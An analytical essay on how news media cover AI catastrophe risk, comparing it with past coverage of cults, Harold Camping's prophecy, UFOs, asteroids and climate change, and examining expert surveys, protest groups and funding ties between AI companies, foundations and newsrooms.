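Scholars of new religious movements, the groups that newspapers usually call cults, documented this kind of treatment decades ago. *An introduction*, a Durham University thesis on British newspapers from 1975 to 1985, found that their tone was predominantly negative but varied widely between movements. Earlier content analysis had found bias and misinformation in the American press, and Richardson and van Driel (1997), in *Journalists' Attitudes toward New Religious Movements*, surveyed religion reporters to find out why. The survey appeared in a journal issue on the subject, and most of the contributors were strongly critical of the press, according to Cimino (1998), in *Findings & Footnotes*. Negative coverage isn't always unfair, and Aum Shinrikyo deserved harsher coverage than it received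 before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Psychological explanation is probably the most powerful of the devices, because it treats believers' arguments as symptoms and so removes any need to ask what their reasons were. In *The Rise and Fall of a Public Witch Hunt*, a journalist describes rewatching a 1990 British television programme about the London Church of Christ. The presenter used the terms "brainwashing" and "mind control" without question, and justified forced "therapy" sessions of some 14 hours a day for up to three weeks as an antidote.

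Protesters get similar treatment, which media scholars call the protest paradigm. Stories that fit it usually emphasise disorder or spectacle, rely on official sources, appeal to public opinion, and use language that makes the group look illegitimate or dangerous. *The manufacture of 'public opinion' by reporters* (McLeod and Hertog, 1992) examined mainstream and alternative coverage of three anarchist protests in Minneapolis, focusing on the informal cues that tell audiences what "the public" thinks. A shot of irritated commuters, for example, can suggest public disapproval without any poll. Coverage also tends to leave out the protesters' grievance, which makes the protest look senseless. A study of 280 protest stories published in Wisconsin newspapers between 1960 and 1999 found that protests seeking reform got more critical treatment than those supporting the status quo.

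An article can use any of these devices and still be fair. In Marantz's profile of the Berkeley researchers, for example, the group's living arrangements were evidence about how independent its members' opinions were. The devices become a problem when an article uses them instead of addressing the argument.

### Harold Camping's two dates

Harold Camping, who ran a Christian radio network, predicted that believers would rise to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that the world would end on October 21. His earlier prediction, for September 1994, had failed. His followers printed more than 100 million pamphlets and put up 5,500 billboards, according to *Oops!*, the historian Matthew Sutton's review of the coverage (2012).

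Most stories gave a short account of Camping's views and some replies from sceptics. The Toronto *Globe and Mail* called his organisation "a fringe group". Few reporters wrote much about who his followers were, though the *New York Times* described the strain their preparations put on their families. Reporters also looked into whether Camping was motivated by money, and concluded that he was sincere. He took no salary and lent his ministry $175,516 in 2009.

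The story was popular. Tiffany Stanley, then at the *New Republic*, noted that the day before the predicted date, the top five entries in Google's list of hot searches all referred to Judgment Day. The website iMediaEthics (2011) argued that the mockery violated the believers' religious freedom, which is a stretch, since that freedom protects people from the government, not from mockery. GetReligion (2011), a site that criticises religion reporting, had a better complaint. It called this "a silly story that didn't need fact checking, apparently," because many of the May reports said that the world would end on May 21, when Camping had said October.

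Sceptical reporters were right about Camping, and their carelessness did little harm. But the mistake shows that reporters who find a claim ridiculous may not bother to describe it accurately. Bode's version of the Coxon story, in which researchers feared that software would become conscious, contains a similar mistake about a much more credible claim.

After May 21, Camping said the judgment had been spiritual. The October date drew far less coverage, and by March 2012 he had called his prediction "incorrect and sinful". Nobody else had been able to examine his reasoning. The historian Paul Boyer told the *Washington Post* that Camping seemed to be the only person who understood the equation.

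### UFOs before and after 2017

For decades, American news outlets treated UFO stories as light relief. In 1997, thousands of people in Arizona reported strange lights. Governor Fife Symington, who said ten years later that he had seen them too, responded with a press conference at which an aide appeared in an alien costume.

On December 16, 2017, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had spent $22 million on a programme to investigate UFO sightings. Senator Harry Reid had asked for the money, and most of it went to a company owned by his friend Robert Bigelow, who believed that aliens had visited Earth. The newspaper also published footage from Navy jets. Reporters could now quote pilots, senators and a former Pentagon official, and officials soon gave them more to cover. A 2021 intelligence report examined 144 sightings and explained only one, as a deflating balloon. In 2022 Congress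 held its first public hearing on the subject in more than 50 years.

The evidence for alien spacecraft had barely improved. In March 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates such sightings reported that it had found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology in any government investigation. "Unidentified" meant only that nobody knew what the object was. The change in tone usefully made it easier for pilots to report what they saw, but it also made it easier to mistake the existence of a programme to study these objects for evidence that they were alien.

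Governments sometimes investigate threats that turn out to be nothing, so a prime minister's speech or a White House task force does not show that AI is dangerous.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

The scientific case for worrying about asteroids developed around 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers could estimate the present danger from craters and counts of asteroids near Earth. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, put the chance of an impact by an object more than a kilometre wide at about one in a thousand per century. Multiplying that chance by the deaths such an impact would cause gives an average of hundreds of deaths a year, similar to the toll of some ordinary natural disasters.

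People still laughed at the asteroid threat, a reaction advocates called the "giggle factor". When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists and humorists made fun of him. Organisers of a scientific conference at first rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the modern hazard. Martin France's *Planetary Defense* (2000), an essay by a US Air Force officer, describes senior defence officials raising their eyebrows at the subject in budget hearings. France also pointed out that "people who will be harmed by an impact" are not a constituency that a politician can court. The same is true of the potential victims of human extinction by AI.

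Suspicion about motives was as common as laughter, and it had some basis. In 1992 weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, met astronomers at Los Alamos to discuss deflecting asteroids, and the organisers kept reporters out. Critics concluded that former Cold Warriors wanted a new enemy for their missile-defence technology. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Others noted that astronomers wanted money for telescopes. Chapman himself thought that some of the weapons scientists had exaggerated the danger from small objects.

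In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see from their gardens. Within days, Congress asked for a search plan, but funding was slow to follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* (2000) reported that NASA had been spending only $2 million a year and that American astronomers still blamed the giggle factor. Even so, Morrison told Congress in testimony published by SpaceRef (2002) that astronomers had already found more than half of the largest objects. By 2013 NASA had found 95% of the thousand or so that could destroy civilisation, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013).

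Asteroid defense now has extensive formal recognition in the United States. Congress made asteroid warning one of NASA's legal purposes in 2005, the agency opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and in 2022 it changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the office had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it, and that NASA had found only about 45% of the objects at least 140 metres wide, half of its target for 2020. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*, published after the Arecibo telescope had gone out of use, still described the field as plagued by the giggle factor.

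Reporters' share of the blame is less clear than advocates suggest. Chapman and France both wanted governments to do more about asteroids, and neither measured the coverage. By Chapman's own account, network news covered the danger respectfully in 1991 and *Newsweek* put it on the cover in 1992. Some coverage was too credulous. In March 1998 newspapers around the world reported that a mile-wide asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, and astronomers withdrew the calculation a day later. Much of the laughter Chapman and France describe was in Congress, at NASA and at conferences, so better journalism might not have got the telescopes built much sooner.

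### Climate change and false balance

The classic study of false balance is Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. The two researchers took a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming from four leading American newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 discussed whether people were contributing to the warming:

| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 stories |
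|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural variation alone | 52.65% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Emphasised doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 5.88% |

Scientists broadly agreed by then that people were contributing to climate change, so a story that split the space evenly misled readers about the state of the science. In 1988 and 1989 most stories had emphasised the human contribution. Equal treatment took over from 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptical scientists became regular sources. Some of these scientists had help, and in 1998 a leaked industry plan proposed to recruit and train sceptical scientists and to measure success partly by the share of news articles that raised doubts.

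Boykoff and Boykoff also coded what the stories reported about action. They found that 78.20% of the 367 relevant stories gave similar attention to cautious and urgent courses, and they counted this as bias too. A critic on the blog Inkstain (2008) objected that the paper confused scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. The objection is sound, because the physics showing that carbon dioxide warms the planet can't settle whether a tax is better than a voluntary scheme. A newspaper that quoted only one side on the tax would be doing its job badly.

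False balance in climate coverage has since become much less common. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% reported them accurately, about 6% gave false balance and about 4% played down or denied the human role. Several conservative papers, including the *Daily Mail*, did worse than the others. The researchers complained that people still cite the 2004 figures as if they described current coverage.

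### What AI researchers think

Boykoff and Boykoff could call the balance false because they had a scientific consensus to compare it with. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of surveys. The best known, by AI Impacts (the group from Marantz's profile), drew answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who received that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

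Critics distrust the survey partly because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take part, but he declined after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four different wordings, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That answers a complaint about one badly phrased question, but not Dietterich's wider point that any of these questions might suggest the idea.

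The other problem is that only about one in seven of those invited replied, and people who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer questions about it. Self-selection can greatly affect results. When the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The AI Impacts sample is much better than that, but its 5% figure is less certain than it appears in headlines.

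Newer evidence is patchy. The November 2026 survey that Sandle reported covered policy rather than the odds of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with Yann LeCun's of effectively zero. It also reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so expertise in building AI is not quite the same as expertise in this question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%. The models agreed with one another far more than human experts do, but they learned from much the same human writing, including news stories, so reporters shouldn't count them as 241 extra experts.

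Someone who answers 5% is hard to classify as a believer or a nonbeliever. That person expects humanity to survive, yet gives odds of disaster 50 times as high as Chapman's odds of a large asteroid impact this century. The comparison is rough because the AI question had no time limit and because Chapman's figure comes from counting rocks and craters rather than from asking people.

| Belief | Who holds it | Support among experts | Can anyone test it before the event? | Who might profit | Official recognition |
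|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world ends in 2011 | A radio preacher and his followers | None; other evangelicals rejected it | No | Nobody obvious | None |
| Some UFOs are alien craft | Enthusiasts, some pilots and officials | Very little | Investigators can check individual sightings | Contractors, authors, broadcasters | Programmes to study sightings; no finding of aliens |
| A large asteroid could devastate Earth | Astronomers | Broad on the danger, less on its priority | Yes; telescopes can find the object and predict its path | Astronomers, weapons laboratories | Laws, a NASA office, a test deflection |
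| People are not causing global warming | A few scientists, some politicians and companies | About 3% | Yes; temperature records and physics count against it | Fossil-fuel companies | Rejected by the UN's scientific panel; some politicians agree |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Leading researchers, company heads, campaigners | Median 5% chance in 2023, with huge disagreement | Partly; researchers can test models for deception and loss of control, but not the final outcome | Disputed; AI companies could gain prestige or face regulation | State law, a UK institute and prime minister; the US president has called it a hoax |

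On most of these measures, the media cover AI catastrophe very differently from Camping's prophecy. It isn't a fringe belief among the public either. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll, taken as the September coverage peaked, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Many people also believe that aliens have visited Earth, so the poll doesn't show that the risk is real.

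### The Zizians

The devices are easiest to see in stories about the Zizians. On January 20, 2025, a US Border Patrol agent and one of a car's two occupants died in a gunfight during a traffic stop in Vermont. Investigators linked the pair in the car to earlier deaths in California and Pennsylvania, and to a loose group that outsiders named after one member's online alias. Several of the group had met around the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where much of the early worry about AI began. They had worried about AI themselves, and also held strict views on animal rights and unusual theories about the two halves of the brain.

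Reporters called the group a cult or "cultlike" and described its black robes, its sleep experiments and its members' mental states. Much of this was fair, because readers reasonably want to know how people accused of murder lived and what they thought.

Some headlines made the killings' connection to AI seem stronger than it was. The *Guardian* used "They wanted to save us from a dark AI future. Then six people were killed". Four months later, a *New York Times* headline had almost the same structure: "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started." In both, "then" suggests that concern about AI led to the killings. But four of the dead were a landlord who had been in a dispute over rent, the parents of one of the group, and an agent at a traffic stop, none of whom worked on AI. The other two were the group's own associates, one of whom the landlord had shot while people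 were attacking him, so the *Guardian*'s count of six also makes the group sound deadlier than it was.

Reporters were right to ask rationalists whether the killings were connected to fear of AI. Someone who believes that everyone's survival is at stake may feel entitled to do almost anything, and a community that prizes following an argument to its conclusion could attract people who follow a bad one. But the group had fallen out with the organisations that work on AI risk years earlier, and in 2019 police arrested four of its members at a protest against one of those organisations. Thousands of people share the fear of AI and have hurt nobody. The killings are evidence about a small group and have no bearing on whether companies can control their AI systems.

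### Protesters outside the office

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe, and it protests only by legal means. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

In the summer of 2025, PauseAI's supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind in London, with a judge and a jury. Business Insider's headline reported their accusation that Google had broken its promises on AI safety, whereas the protest paradigm would predict a story about the costumes. The protesters said Google had released a version of Gemini without promptly publishing the safety information it had committed to publish. That August, *TIME* covered largely the same complaint because 60 British parliamentarians had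 signed a letter about it that PauseAI organised, which made it a story about lawmakers.

Stop AI's coverage fits the paradigm better. In November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman to serve him with a subpoena for the trial of Stop AI members who had blocked OpenAI's doors. The interruption made a dramatic clip, but someone who saw only that might not have learned why the protesters had blocked the doors.

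Later that month, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. *WIRED*'s report relied on police and the company's internal messages, the kind of official sources the paradigm predicts. A reporter probably had few alternatives that afternoon. Employees might have been in danger, and Stop AI itself had cut ties with the man and said it was worried about what he might do. But such coverage becomes a problem if it is most of what the public hears about the group.

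These examples suggest that coverage depends on a group's tactics as well as its beliefs. PauseAI and Stop AI hold similar views about extinction, and PauseAI got its argument into a headline by accusing a named company of breaking a specific promise. When protesters block a door, the stories are mostly about the blockade. But two groups and a few stories are too few to establish a pattern. Nobody seems to have coded coverage of AI protests the way researchers have coded coverage of other protests.

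### Too much room, or too little?

The complaints about climate and asteroid coverage are consistent, because in both cases the critics wanted coverage to follow the evidence and the judgment of people who knew it well, rather than the number of people on each side. Climate sceptics were a minority who had failed to persuade scientists studying the same evidence, whereas the astronomers were outnumbered because hardly anybody else had looked, and most who did came to agree.

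Both sides of the AI debate can cite climate coverage as a precedent. Sceptics see the people who expect extinction as the vocal minority. Most researchers who answered the 2023 survey thought that humanity would probably survive, but someone who is nearly certain of doom makes better television than someone who puts the chance at 3%. An interview that pits Yudkowsky against one doubter could leave viewers thinking that the field is split between certainty and dismissal, when many researchers are somewhere in between. People who warn of catastrophe see those who deny any danger as the minority, and industry spending against regulation reminds them of the oil companies' campaign.

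The charge of false balance doesn't quite work for coverage of AI catastrophe risk, because there is no expert consensus to measure the coverage against. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the nearest equivalent to the UN's climate panel, and its 2025 edition reported that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. When experts are divided, quoting both sides is accurate, and calling it false balance assumes that one side is already known to be right.

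The asteroid precedent closely matches the social side of the AI story. Qualified people described an unlikely but enormous disaster, audiences knew it from films, and critics suspected the experts of wanting money. The critics were partly right about the money, but the hazard was real. A reporter who dismissed the subject because Edward Teller promoted nuclear weapons would have missed it, and a reporter who dismisses AI risk because Anthropic sells AI could make the same mistake.

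The asteroid comparison fits the evidence much less well. Asteroids have hit the Earth before, and anyone with a telescope can check an orbit. Each large asteroid found to be on a safe path also reduces the danger from surprises, but no test of an AI model can yet do that for later models. The remedies differ even more. Looking for asteroids cost NASA about $2 million a year in the late 1990s, and even its new $1.6 billion telescope threatens nobody's business. Halting advanced AI could cost far more and might delay new medicines. People who would bear those losses are entitled to ask for more evidence than Congress needed to fund telescopes.

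On balance, the asteroid case is the better guide to whether the warning deserves a serious hearing. Enough well-informed people think the danger is real that laughing at it or dismissing it as anxiety is poor reporting. For deciding how much weight to give each estimate, the climate case is more useful. Few of the researchers surveyed were nearly certain of extinction, and many who thought survival likely still gave a chance of disaster too large to ignore, so a story that presents only certain doom and flat dismissal misrepresents the field. Inkstain's distinction applies to the remedies. Even a reporter convinced that AI is dangerous should quote opponents of a particular bill, because the bill might not help even if the danger is real.

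A warning that comes with a date can end up looking like Camping's failed prophecy. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, Coxon's fear that AI could kill people by the end of the decade will look much the same, and headlines will probably say so. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within ten years would be much harder to fault, because the ten years would not be over and he never said extinction was the more likely outcome. Reporters could avoid some trouble by printing the odds next to the date now. For the wider field, they could report that half of the researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

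## Whose voices and money shape the coverage?

Most outside sources in AI news are company people and scientists, at least in the years researchers have studied, but journalists themselves provide more of the interpretation than those two groups combined. Foundations worried about catastrophe pay some reporters' salaries, AI companies pay publishers for their archives, and some publishers are suing AI companies. Readers have reason to be suspicious of all this, but nobody seems to have shown that any of it changed how a newsroom covers AI catastrophe risk.

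### Who gets quoted

Communication scholars say that people have "standing" when the news presents them as speakers with arguments of their own, and not merely as people whom others discuss. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, measured who had it in eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They found 2,594 articles that mentioned AI between November 2020 and November 2022. Eleven coders dropped the articles that offered no view of AI, and in the other 1,588 they recorded each interpretation and who voiced it. The researchers also had software look for speakers, with very different results:

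| Type of speaker | Share according to human coders | Share according to software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Experts who are not scientists | 6.3% | Almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Military and courts | Marginal | 6.2% |
| Citizens | Marginal | 5.8% |

The human figures are more reliable than the software's, because the software counted any named person or organisation that was the subject of a sentence. "Joe Biden visited a chip factory" would count Biden as a political voice on AI. The software also missed most of the journalists, who seldom name themselves in their own articles. The paper reports no significant difference between the two methods, but this is probably a misprint, because the test result it gives would be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

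Of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, about 36% came from business, 31% from scientists and 9% from politicians. Industry was further ahead in an earlier British study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen. About a third of the sources in the articles they examined came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and most of the articles were about companies' products and announcements. Companies have an advantage as sources that is hard to remove, because outsiders usually can't examine a model before its release.

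One of the frames in Zai and colleagues' study of newspapers, "boon and bane", covers both AI as salvation and AI as apocalypse. Business people and politicians who used it were the most euphoric, while campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts leaned towards the apocalypse. But the sample ends two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it misses the extinction statement that the chief executives signed six months after the release.

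By September 2026 the most prominent voices were current and former company researchers, who don't fit these categories well. Evan Hubinger, for example, is a scientist, an employee of a company that was about to go public, and a critic of that company's readiness. A reporter who introduces him with only one of those descriptions leaves out information readers need.

### Grants for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, is the main channel for money from people concerned about AI catastrophe. Its fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, puts the center's income at about $26 million. Of that, 89% came from Coefficient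 Giving, the foundation Politico wrote about in 2023 when it was called Open Philanthropy, and 8% came from Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers.

Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, were both early investors in Anthropic. So a suspicious reader could look for two biases in a Tarbell reporter's work, one towards alarm about AI and one in favor of Anthropic.

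Tarbell's rules are meant to prevent both. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the organization keeps a "strict firewall" between funding and journalism and never directs assignments or angles (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, 2025). People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said fellows work under the outlets' own editors.

Tani's article was about a dispute over one of these fellows, who wrote NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) in October 2025. The story reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter rather than about the facts. The Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors, appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure after the complaint.

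OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, but it was weak. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, about 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, and the institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the money as support for a different programme, which pays established journalists for particular projects. Money for one programme can free up money for another, but this was very different from a campaign group hiring a reporter to write about itself.

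Funding is more likely to affect which subjects get covered (agenda-setting) than how they are covered (framing). The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting staff can keep a reporter whose salary someone else pays, and NBC's fellow covers AI. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright found a similar effect across foundation-funded international news in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019). The foundations did not dictate content, but journalists drifted towards topics that matched the foundations' priorities.

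Tani, who thought editors should be wary of the fellowships, acknowledged that fellows had written stories favourable to AI and stories critical of Anthropic. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, and Transformer's comparison of the two federal safety bills was among the harshest articles about Anthropic's draft. This is some evidence against a bias towards Anthropic, but not against a bias towards stricter rules.

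The sums are growing. In October 2026, Tarbell pledged to give newsrooms and other media projects $10 million by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR is to get a separate $250,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Roose wrote the *New York Times* profiles of Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky more than a year earlier, so the grant can't explain them, but listeners have more reason to ask whether it influences the podcast.

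Vox launched its Future Perfect section in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The section was inspired by effective altruism, a movement discussed below. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation gave it a grant for a reporting project, which Vox paused when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The foundation of James McClave, an early Anthropic investor, also funds the section, and Vox has disclosed that tie in its articles about Anthropic.

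Other outlets have been slower to disclose financial ties. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in March 2024, which were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. It also paid $50,000 to Jasmine Sun, a writer in its residency programme. On November 18, 2026, the day Anthropic set its share price, the *New York Times* published an article by Sun about what the company's employees believe, without mentioning the payment. *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), published by 凤凰网, takes these details from the partisan finance blog ZeroHedge and adds that there is no direct evidence of interference. Omidyar Network says its residents have complete editorial autonomy. Sun lists its support on her own website, where few *Times* readers would have known to look, and writes that she works without outside editorial oversight.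 The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that the *Guardian* added a disclosure about Omidyar's Anthropic shares only after an AI series had launched.

Some philanthropic money instead supports reporting on AI's present effects. The Pulitzer Center pays reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate subjects such as surveillance and data centres. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The Center has thus taken a position on extinction warnings, and editors should disclose its grants as carefully as Tarbell's.

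### Licensing deals and lawsuits

AI companies pay the press far more than foundations worried about AI risk do. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let OpenAI use its articles. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, nearly ten times the total funding Tarbell has received.

| Tie | Amount and date | Which way it might push a story |
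|---|---|---|
| News Corp licenses articles to OpenAI | Reportedly over $250 million over five years, from May 2024 | Gentler on OpenAI |
| The *New York Times* licenses articles to Amazon | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year, from May 2025 | Gentler on Amazon, and perhaps on Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested |
| OpenAI gives money to US newsrooms | $25 million in cash by October 2026 | Gentler on OpenAI, keener on AI in newsrooms |
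| OpenAI buys TBPN, a technology talk show | Reportedly low hundreds of millions, April 2026 | Gentler on OpenAI |
| The *New York Times* sues OpenAI and Microsoft | Filed December 2023; claims billions in damages | Harsher on both companies |

*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) is the source of the figure for newsroom grants. Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, would accept the money but thinks recipients should remember that OpenAI probably sees it as marketing. Half of the additional $10 million that OpenAI committed to newsroom fellowships in September 2026 was credit for its own products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The purchase of TBPN, covered in Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), is the most direct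 tie in the table because OpenAI now owns the outlet.

It is easier to say how these ties might affect coverage of a company than coverage of catastrophe. A publisher suing OpenAI might welcome stories that make the company look reckless. But the publishers' legal argument is that the models are built on copied journalism, which makes the models sound less impressive, while a story about extinction makes them sound frighteningly capable. A newspaper that wants to win its case has no obvious reason to prefer either portrayal.

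Research on other industries suggests that commercial ties can influence coverage. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen, found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more. No one seems to have tested licensing deals in a similar way, though a study could compare a newspaper's coverage of OpenAI's safety failures before and after a deal with coverage in newspapers that signed none.

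Individual cases show no consistent link between financial ties and coverage. Two years into its parent company's deal with OpenAI, the *Journal* published the exclusive on Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *TIME* has licensed its archive to OpenAI and has had four Tarbell fellows on staff, and its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic. *TIME* has so many ties that a critic could find a financial explanation for almost anything it prints about AI.

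### Are warnings of doom a form of marketing?

Many critics think the sources' own conflict of interest matters most. They say AI companies talk about doom because it helps them. Several wrote this after September's coverage, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

One version is that warnings of catastrophe work as hype, because saying a product might end the world makes it seem powerful, and therefore worth investing in and using. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, argues that the industry uses fantasies of technological dominance to cover up financial weakness. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, treats the idea of a killer machine as a standard part of the hype.

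Another version is that leading firms might exaggerate the danger to get strict rules if those rules entrench large companies, as Deborah Raji said of licensing. A third is that the warning steers regulation towards imaginary problems. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) says the threat serves to "misdirect both opposition and regulation", and Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, complains that journalists waste time on science fiction.

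In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, the veteran media critic Jeff Jarvis (2026) objected to a Politico headline that used "AI doomers" for the voters and campaigners who had opposed AI companies in the midterms. He reserves the word for AI builders who say their technology could doom humanity and that they should therefore have "unfettered control over it". That definition fits a company that says it must build superintelligence before somebody worse does, but it poorly describes Yudkowsky or Coxon, who want companies to stop building it.

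There is some evidence for the marketing claim. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and got worldwide publicity for a system that now seems weak. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that AI could do great harm and suggested a federal licensing agency. Companies can also use safety as a brand. Fortune (2024) linked a run of departures from OpenAI, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever and technology chief Mira Murati, to the company's changing attitude to safety. Both then founded their own AI companies, and Sutskever named his Safe Superintelligence.

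The claim about rules is poorly supported by how AI companies have responded to actual bills. Companies hoping to shelter behind strict rules would presumably have welcomed some of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, although it would have applied only to very expensive models and so spared most start-ups. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's safety law. Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation, but it circulated a federal draft that safety advocates considered too weak.

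Opposition to bills does much less to undermine the claim that AI companies use warnings of danger as hype. A company that wanted its technology to seem impressively dangerous, but didn't want regulation, would warn in general terms and resist particular laws, which is roughly what OpenAI did. The industry's behaviour towards the press is stronger evidence against the claim. Tani reported in 2025 that OpenAI and its allies were trying to make the media's portrayal of AI more positive. A company that thought frightening stories were good for business would have little reason to do that.

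Many of the people who warn also have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning of the danger before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Miles Brundage, whose resignation prompted the Fortune article, wrote about companies' incentives to cut corners on safety, which is unlikely to help them attract business.

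So marketing is a poor explanation for where the warning came from, but a better one for why some executives repeat it so vaguely. A company can also profit from a warning that its author believes. Anthropic went public ten weeks after Coxon's post, so the warnings didn't scare investors away, but that doesn't show that they attracted any.

Reporters can ask what an executive who warns of catastrophe wants done about it, and what the executive's own company would have to give up, rather than guess at motives. Support for a specific bill that could delay the company's next model is much harder to dismiss as advertising than a call for a global conversation about AI's dangers, which commits the company to nothing.

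### Two critics of reporters' silence about ideology

Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Émile Torres complain that reporters quote people who warn of extinction without explaining the movements many of those people come from. One, the rationalist movement, grew up around online forums, mainly LessWrong, whose members try to improve their reasoning and decisions. Many of them came to see advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Another, effective altruism, encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and one wing of it prioritizes preventing human extinction.

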